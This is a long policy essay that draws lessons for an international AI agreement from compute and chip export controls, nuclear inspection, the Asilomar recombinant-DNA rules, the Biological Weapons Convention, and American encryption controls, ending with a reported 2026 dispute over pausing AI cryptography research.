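Most plans for an AI agreement depend on controlling compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Advanced chips would have the role that fissile material has in nuclear agreements, and in some ways they are easier to control. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the best AI chips. Chips are also separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them like fuel assemblies instead of weighing them like plutonium powder.

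The difficulty is that the number of chips needed for a given model keeps falling. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier.

Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second during training. A run of $10^{26}$ operations would therefore need about 32,000 H100s running for three months and draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a small town. A power company or an analyst studying satellite images could notice a site that size. A run of $10^{25}$ operations would need only 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, and would be much easier to hide among ordinary data centres.

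The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOPs of training compute could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOPs. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

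backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls Kaplan's figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since groups too small to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. A reply points out that the statement covers most of Anthropic's models, so the largest may have used more. Our World in Data reports an estimate of $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and finds that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

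Anthropic also uses far more compute than its final training runs require. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations would cost about $140 million, so most of the money must go on other things, such as serving customers and testing research ideas.

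Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in research compute explains much of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, and that AI itself accounts for less than half of it, rather than the 80% METR estimated. If so, limiting a company's total research compute would slow its research even if its individual training runs were small. Kaplan's figure is therefore a stronger objection to thresholds for single runs than to controlling chips in general. But the figure still matters for keeping AI from small groups, because they can copy methods that a large company spent billions of dollars discovering.

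Nuclear controls faced a similar problem as enrichment plants shrank. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge was one of the largest buildings in the world. A centrifuge plant that makes enough highly enriched uranium for one significant quantity a year needs about 500 square metres and less than 100 kilowatts, according to an analysis that Cochran quotes. That is a small fraction of the power needed for a training run of $10^{25}$ operations. Nuclear controls survived this change partly because suppliers restricted the sale of centrifuge parts, intelligence agencies watched the trade, and any bomb still needed kilograms of uranium.

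Copied weights are a more serious problem, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. DeepSeek's R1, for example, fits on a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Once someone has published or stolen the weights of a dangerous model, chip controls can limit how many copies people run, but can't realistically prevent people from running the model at all.

### Export controls and smuggling

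The United States has experimented with chip controls since October 2022, when it banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China and restricted sales of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that transferred data between chips more slowly to comply with the rules. The government banned the H800 a year later, but Chinese companies had already bought many of them, and DeepSeek used about 2,000 to train the model underlying R1.

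US policy on chip exports has since changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip sales to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped them in May before companies had to comply. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, then allowed the sales that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25%. The Commerce Department changed its rules in January 2026 to consider such sales case by case.

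Smuggling has weakened the controls further. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. If the middle estimate is right and the smuggled chips were as fast as H100s, 32,000 of them would be less than a quarter of the 2024 total. But smugglers sell to many buyers, and a large training run needs its chips in one place or linked by very fast connections.

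The controls have probably still slowed Chinese companies, which remain well behind in computing power, but they have not kept those companies from making models nearly as good as American ones. It is also hard to isolate the effect of chip controls themselves, because the policy changed so often and had loopholes from the start.

Better tracking might reduce chip smuggling. A server at a known location can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. In 2025, members of Congress proposed requiring some form of location check on exported chips. A country could use similar checks in an international agreement, though it would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

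### Verifying how people use chips

Counting chips shows who has computing power, but most agreements would also require checking how people use it. Baker considers rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips, with built-in mechanisms to record how the chips are used. A rule might require a company to stop training a model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a certain level.

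He expects companies and governments to object to the risk of exposing secrets, the expense, and the lack of any precedent. On secrecy, he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were. He estimates that inspecting data centres would cost at most about as much as nuclear inspections. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, which is less than Anthropic now spends on compute in two days. As for precedent, all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors started with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities.

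Baker's optimism depends on governments making preparations first. Engineers need a secure way to check chips without revealing the models or data on them, and governments need to set up a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly in a crisis. His comparison shows that states have accepted similarly intrusive inspections before, but it cannot show that the chip mechanisms will work against a government that wants to defeat them.

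*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system closer to material accounting. AI companies would log all their computing work and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In the paper's example, an agreement to slow down would cut this share from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

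Lyman's calculation for Rokkasho suggests comparing the 6% error with the amount that could do harm. If the 6% is a share of all compute, it would be worth about $2.4 billion a year at a company that spends $40 billion a year on compute, enough for about 17 training runs of $10^{26}$ operations. Auditors could therefore confirm that a company had slowed down overall, but could not rule out that it was secretly training another frontier model. To rule that out, they would need other evidence, such as reports from staff who were free to disclose violations, much as nuclear inspectors need seals, cameras and intelligence.

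### What would persuade states to join

American export controls deny China chips and offer it nothing in return. "Chips for Peace", O'Keefe's 2024 proposal modelled on Eisenhower's speech, is meant to add such an offer. As Hatz summarises it, member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and jointly restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to non-members.

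This might attract countries that could not realistically build frontier models themselves. They would get AI services, as many countries got reactors under the NPT. But they might resent a club that kept the most powerful technology for its founders, a complaint that non-nuclear states have made about the NPT for decades. China would have less reason to join on these terms, because it already has frontier companies and is developing its own chips.

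Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argued in 2025 that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread. They argued that the Baruch Plan had failed because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz reports that they concluded a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would mean and how restraint would benefit them all.

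The dates broadly support this. The United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other by 1968, but not in 1946. Other causes changed in the same years, though. China's nuclear test in 1964 showed both superpowers that the bomb was spreading, and the Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep it from West Germany. The IAEA's statute took effect in July 1957, a month before the first successful Soviet test of an intercontinental missile. Mutual vulnerability may have been necessary for the treaty, but governments set up the inspection agency earlier, when they had agreed on much less.

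The treaty was also easier for the superpowers to accept than the Baruch Plan because it did not require them to give up any bombs. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep the most dangerous models from everyone else. Both governments might want that, since neither gains when criminals or terrorists get such models. But they would have to stop their own companies from publishing the models' weights. The race between the two countries could also continue, as the nuclear arms race did after the NPT opened for signature in 1968. The combined American and Soviet arsenals grew from about 39,000 warheads that year to more than 60,000 by 1986.

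## Genetic engineering and biological weapons in the 1970s

In February 1975, scientists who had paused some of their own experiments agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering, which they largely followed. A treaty banning biological weapons took effect the next month. It had no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it from the start.

### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA, the molecule that carries genes, from different organisms. Bacteria could then copy this "recombinant" DNA as they multiplied. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning an experiment that would put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), another biologist telephoned Berg to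 object, and Berg postponed that part of the work after consulting colleagues.

By 1973 a new method had made joining DNA much easier, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Berg chaired the Academy's committee, which published its advice in July 1974 as a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. One type might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other involved DNA from animal viruses. The committee admitted that it was concerned about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

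Time's *Doomsday* compared the biologists' request to the physicists' 1939 attempt at self-censorship, which failed when the Paris group refused to join. The biologists' request also drew protests, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The request was easier to accept than Szilard's. It covered only some experiments, left scientists free to publish, and came with a promise of an international meeting early the next year. The signers also included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the new method together and were giving up experiments of their own.

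### Asilomar and the graded rules

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose whom to invite. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be sued for accidents and that government agencies might regulate their laboratories. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to finish what they had begun. The next morning they voted to resume most of the work under safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, but they included Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

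The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It described four levels of containment, each adding precautions to the one before.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
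| Low | No use of the mouth to draw up liquids; entry for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work likely to produce airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves; lower air pressure inside the laboratory than outside; weakened organisms |
| High | Airlocks, showers and changes of clothing; treatment of exhaust air and waste; weakened organisms that have passed rigorous tests |

The weakened organisms were bacteria and viruses that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so they gave protection even when someone made a mistake. If a laboratory accidentally released bacteria once in ten years, and a weakened strain had one chance in a million of surviving outside, bacteria would escape and survive about once in ten million years, assuming the two were independent. The scientists still wanted to defer a few experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, because they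 did not trust any containment then available.

The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, adopted the statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, with physical containment levels from P1 to P4. Scientists who broke the guidelines risked losing their grants. Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, preferred guidelines to a law partly because they would be easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency paying for the research should not also regulate it. The Atomic Energy Commission had faced the same conflict of interest.

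The Asilomar scientists had expected to change the rules as they learned more. In 1977, experts at a meeting concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. The NIH eased the rules for work with *E. coli* in January 1979, after years of experiments without harm. This is close to what Collingridge recommended and a counterexample to the worry that early rules become entrenched. It probably helped that changing the rules did not require amending a statute, and that scientists, who had to work under the rules, had a large part in revising them.

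Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) judge in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the fears of 1975 were greatly overstated. If so, the episode shows that scientists can impose precautions and later lift them, but it provides little evidence of how well the rules would have worked against a serious hazard. It also doesn't show that the precautions were a mistake, since the later evidence wasn't available in 1975.

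### Cambridge and the biotechnology companies

Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, told the Asilomar conference in a letter that the public had to take part in decisions about genetic engineering. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. The public did take part the following year in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory.

The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper and called hearings. The first was on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. In July the city council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an account from the time, says the moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment.

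The council also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board agreed that the research could go ahead, but wanted stricter precautions than the NIH required. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance requiring these precautions. Even Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted for it, as The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported.

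Local law became more important as companies took up the technique. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause, and that Boyer's efforts to commercialise it led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. The NIH could threaten a university's grants, but it had no such leverage over companies without them. The National Library of Medicine says other federal agencies compelled private laboratories to follow the guidelines. However, Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that the guidelines did not bind private companies, and Imperiale and Casadevall describe the companies' compliance as voluntary.

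Cambridge's rules did bind companies. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in the city. The company was negotiating with the city at the time to grow bacteria at 100 times the permitted scale. Afterward, its president took water samples from the sewers and answered officials' questions.

Scheffler argues that biotechnology companies nevertheless came to see local rules as an advantage. Companies and their investors knew what Cambridge would require, whereas a town without rules might turn against a laboratory after a company had paid to build it. By 2024, 90 communities in Greater Boston had rules of this kind, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Harvard and MIT would have attracted many of these companies anyway, so the rules may have contributed only a little, but they clearly did not drive the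 industry away.

### Ethics and weapons

The organisers of the Asilomar conference focused on the danger of accidents. Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* quotes the historian Susan Wright's criticism that they had to exclude "the most fundamental questions" about military, industrial and medical uses. Cambridge's review board also set aside the philosophical questions about genetic engineering.

This narrowness probably made agreement possible. Vermeer contrasts the 1974 pause with later calls for scientists to stop altering the genes of human embryos in ways that children would inherit. That debate involved many more people, larger commercial interests and deep ethical disagreements. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. His work breached Chinese regulations, and he later received a three-year prison sentence.

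The Asilomar conference left out weapons, which was a more serious gap. According to Cobb (2025), *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, David Baltimore opened the conference for the organisers by calling biological warfare a very serious issue but said the meeting was not designed to deal with it. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against engineering microbes for military purposes. The organisers left this out, and Baltimore explained that participants were split over whether it was a practical question or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry.

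The omission may have made little legal difference. An American arms control official soon told Baltimore that the existing treaty covered new biological weapons, and the treaty's members confirmed in 1980 that it covered recombinant DNA. But according to Cobb, the Soviet Union had already begun a weapons programme that used recombinant DNA when a Soviet delegate said, on the last day at Asilomar, that the scientific community could remain united in a politically divided world.

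### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return. In April 1972 countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It took effect in March 1975 and was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

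Britain's draft would also have banned research on biological weapons and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, as Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Cross (2021) explains that American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept on-site verification.

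Verification would have been difficult even with Soviet consent. The convention allows members to keep dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, such as developing vaccines, so inspectors would have had to judge what a laboratory was for. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had rejected ordinary inspection of atomic plants for a similar reason. Biological inspectors would also have had no equivalent of fissile material to measure, because a small sample of microbes can be grown to replace a large stock.

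At the end of 1971, just before the treaty was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. In 1979 a secret Soviet facility accidentally released anthrax, killing 66 people (Hoover Institution, 2025). The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Other members of the treaty had no right to inspect the site and could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The programme continued under Russia into the 1990s.

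Imperiale and Casadevall call the convention a remarkable achievement. It has 188 members, and they know of no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since it took effect. Their essay does not mention the Soviet programme. The treaty may have helped prevent attacks, but the absence of attacks is weak evidence that members have kept their promise not to develop weapons. Many of them probably never wanted such weapons.

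An unverified ban can be better than no ban. It gives governments that intend to comply a common rule, and makes a discovered violation harder to excuse. But other countries may relax because of a promise they cannot check, which makes cheating more rewarding.

### Voluntary restraint in AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, deliberately imitating the biologists. The researchers endorsed 23 principles, including that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. The principles covered ethical and military questions that the biologists had avoided at Berg's conference, but they did not name any experiment to defer, and no funder made them a condition of its grants.

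The institute's open letter of March 2023 was more specific, asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Vermeer says the call was promptly ignored, "even by many of its authors and signatories". Elon Musk, for example, signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Most of the people who requested the 2023 pause could not carry it out themselves, whereas those who requested the 1974 pause included the people who had developed the technique.

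That September, Anthropic also promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Like the Asilomar rules, the policy set stricter precautions for more dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One executive said such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new version instead provides for a safety roadmap, published risk reports, external review and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) says it keeps what worked and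 makes the company's decisions more transparent. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

Changing a safety policy with experience is reasonable, and the Asilomar scientists planned to do so. The NIH relaxed its rules because the experiments seemed less dangerous than scientists had feared. Competition is a different kind of reason to relax rules, because it is not evidence that the danger has fallen.

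Anthropic's policy may still have had a lasting effect. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks of this kind have been a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Asilomar's rules also lasted because a public body adopted them.

### Which conditions of 1974 are missing

Vermeer attributes the success of the 1974 pause largely to a fairly small community of researchers who shared norms and agreed that the risks were worth taking seriously. Many more people work on AI, and they disagree more about its risks. But only a handful of companies can train frontier models, far fewer than the laboratories that could do recombinant DNA work in 1974. A pause in training frontier models would therefore require fewer parties to agree, although they would include rivals in the United States and China.

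Public funding is a clearer difference between genetic engineering and AI. The NIH could require researchers to follow a conference statement as a condition of its grants, which paid for much of the research in the United States and some in Europe. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so a government that wants similar influence has to use law, its own purchases or control over chips.

Commercial pressure was weaker in 1974 than it is in AI now, though Stanford's patent application shows that it already existed. No company was selling a product made with recombinant DNA, and the pause lasted only seven months. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would grow nearly fourfold in that time ($2^{7/3.6} \approx 3.8$). The biologists all stopped together, but an AI company that paused alone for seven months could lose customers and investors to its competitors.

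Vermeer also lists genetic engineering as a technology that, unlike AI, has no dual uses, and deliberately leaves biological weapons out of the comparison. But genetic engineering did have military uses, so the biologists' success is more relevant to AI than the comparison suggests. It is also less encouraging, because the voluntary rules did nothing to control those uses.

According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. A national law could solve that problem among domestic companies, much as Cambridge's ordinance applied the same rules to every biotechnology company in the city. It would not bind companies abroad, though a treaty could. But the Soviet programme is a strong reason not to rely on an unverified treaty when a government badly wants what it has promised not to build.

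## Government control of encryption, from the 1970s to 2026

Encryption needs only mathematics and an ordinary computer, so it is harder to police than the Soviet biological weapons programme, which needed buildings that an inspector could have visited. The American government still tried to control it from the 1970s, first by restraining publication and then by restricting exports.

### What encryption does

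Encryption turns a message into gibberish that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can turn back. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that the padlock symbol in a web browser means the connection is encrypted. A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write in secret first had to share a key, for example by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which removed this step. Three MIT researchers devised a system called RSA the next year. In RSA, each person publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps a second key that decrypts them. RSA is secure because it is easy for a computer to multiply two large prime numbers but hard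 to recover them from the product. The Americans found these methods independently of mathematicians working for British intelligence, who had discovered them a few years earlier but kept their work secret until 1997.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications and also protects American ones. Strong encryption helps it protect communications but makes collecting them harder, because spies can use the same encryption programs as banks.

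### The dispute over publication

According to Vermeer, NSA officials first tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, sent the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers a letter warning that a planned symposium might break weapons export rules. Vermeer attributes the letter to the agency, but the agency denied having requested it. Hellman presented his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyers were worried. MIT stopped mailing the RSA paper to the thousands of *Scientific American* readers who had requested it, and resumed in December.

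After bad publicity and hearings in Congress, the National Security Agency began to discuss its concerns about cryptography research publicly. In 1979 it opened talks with academics through the National Science Foundation and the American Council on Education. The resulting study group proposed in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and the researchers could refuse. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought no restraint was necessary.

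Vermeer credits these talks with a consensus that the government had a legitimate interest in reviewing research, within limits. The review was much like the one Gregory Breit organised for fission papers in 1940, but it began later in the technology's development. The basic methods had been public for about four years, so reviewers could at most slow improvements to them.

### Export limits and PGP

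American law treated encryption products as munitions, and companies needed permission to sell strong ones abroad. From 1992 they could get quick approval for software with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found such a key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key takes 12 seconds, every 56-bit key nine days, and every 128-bit key about $10^{20}$ years. By then, many others could also break keys that were short enough for the NSA to break.

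Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, showed how little the export rules could do to stop free software from spreading. In 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email and files, and others soon copied it abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book, and the export rules did not cover books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version and turned them back into a working program.

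### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key while letting the police listen. Each chip had its own built-in key. The government would split a copy of that key between two agencies, an arrangement called key escrow, and investigators with legal authorisation could obtain both halves. At the start of a call, the chip sent the key for that call, encrypted so that investigators could recover it.

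The NSA had designed the encryption method and kept it secret, so outsiders could not check it properly. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held. The scheme was voluntary, so criminals could avoid the chip.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the part that gave the police access. The receiving chip checked the block of data with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could find a false block that passed the check by trying about that many random ones. The call would still be strongly encrypted, but the police could not use the false block to decrypt it. Few people outside the government bought the telephones, and the scheme had effectively ended by 1996.

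### Why the controls gave way

As banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on encryption, the restrictions did more economic harm. In 1996 the National Research Council published a study of encryption policy, known as the CRISIS report, which concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages". Most of the committee members had received classified briefings, so officials could not easily object that they had not seen the secret evidence.

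Several people also challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program without a licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeal panel agreed in 1999. The appeal court then withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeal court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were justified. In Washington, a judge had earlier upheld the government's refusal to let an engineer export a disk containing code that he could freely export as a book. The cases made the controls harder to defend, but no final appeal ruling struck them down.

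In January 2000 the government let companies export ordinary consumer products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. People could publish source code online if they notified the government.

Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but motivated users could still get it, probably including those who most worried the agencies. He finds some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Although the controls applied only to exports, they also slowed the use of strong encryption inside the United States.

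Repealing the export rules did not undo all the damage, because the government could not remove the weak code already in other people's equipment. Engineers had built weak "export-grade" encryption options into technical standards, and many websites still supported them in 2015, when researchers showed that an attacker could trick browsers into using them. Vermeer notes that export-grade encryption was also implicated in flaws that researchers found in 2023 in a radio standard used by police and emergency services.

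The benefits are harder to judge because the agencies keep them secret. Several years of easier eavesdropping may have been very valuable, but nobody outside the government can weigh that against the drawbacks. Vermeer emphasises the loss of consensus. Officials had won cooperation in 1979 by talking to researchers, but they largely stopped doing so while private use of encryption grew. This led to lasting distrust, especially of the NSA.

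### The elliptic-curve seeds

A minor mystery about American encryption standards shows how people can distrust even sound work. Elliptic-curve cryptography is a form of public-key cryptography that needs shorter keys than RSA. Its users can share the same curve, a type of equation, and in 2000 the American standards agency NIST published a set of recommended curves.

Whoever chooses a curve might pick one with a weakness that only they know. To guard against this, the designers started with an arbitrary number, called a seed, scrambled it with a mathematical procedure that is hard to reverse, and used the result to define the curve. But a dishonest designer could still try many seeds until one gave a weak curve. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation.

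The suspicion was reasonable. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA did put a backdoor, a hidden means of access, in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. The usual story about the curves was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds from a joke sentence about himself and a colleague and later forgot the wording.

In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic used a Claude model to find the real source of the seeds. They came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on the computer's clock. The cryptographer Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds (Valsorda 2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*). The seed for P-256, for example, came from a clock reading on 16 August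 1997.

This leaves very little room for cheating. In 2017 Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how the agency might have reached a rare class of weak curves if it had about $2^{70}$ seeds to choose from. Even if the agency could pick any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed, it had only about a billion choices ($2^{30}$), about a trillionth of the number needed. Valsorda could not find out why the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the agency published, though he thinks a bug is possible.

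According to Valsorda, years of speculation harmed confidence in a robust system. He now recommends these curves over Bernstein's competing design. Anthropic says most researchers already trusted the curves, so the harm was limited. Still, a few lines of explanation in 2000 could have prevented it without weakening security. Later the agency could not have given a reliable explanation, because the people involved misremembered the method and could not find the records.

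### The request to pause research in 2026

AI has made the agency's old worry about published research more urgent. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that Claude had found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The company first shared the attack with HAWK's designers and coordinated with NIST and the rest of the government, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. This resembled the voluntary review of the 1980s. The discovery cost about $100,000 in computing, which many organisations could afford if they had a comparable model.

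On 3 December *The New York Times* reported a much broader request. In *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal (2026) writes that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research, with any further work going to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that it is unclear whether every company paused.

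Accounts of what the NSA wants still conflict. Abdullahi (2026), in *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research*, cites a Reuters report that the agency was considering such limits. According to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026), a directive with unclear legal authority also covers Google and would cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause.

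In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027. They announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

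The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, distinguishes caution about disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She supports giving defenders time to respond before researchers publish a dangerous result. But people trust an encryption system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain mathematical discoveries. A pause would therefore stop friendly researchers without stopping adversaries. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, similarly argues that limits on finding flaws could leave Americans more exposed.

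Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports Goldwasser's view that such discoveries are hard to contain. This is only moderate evidence, because both companies have some of the world's most capable models, and a group with weaker ones might need much longer. The agency also has a reasonable argument that nobody can steal a result that does not exist yet. A delay would help because a defence is available and organisations need time to install it.

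But a pause would also stop researchers from testing that defence. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, one of the main foundations of the post-quantum standards. Goldwasser says the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use. If a practical attack exists, defenders need to find it before the whole internet has moved to the new standards. Keeping specific findings confidential for a limited time therefore seems easier to justify than stopping the research.

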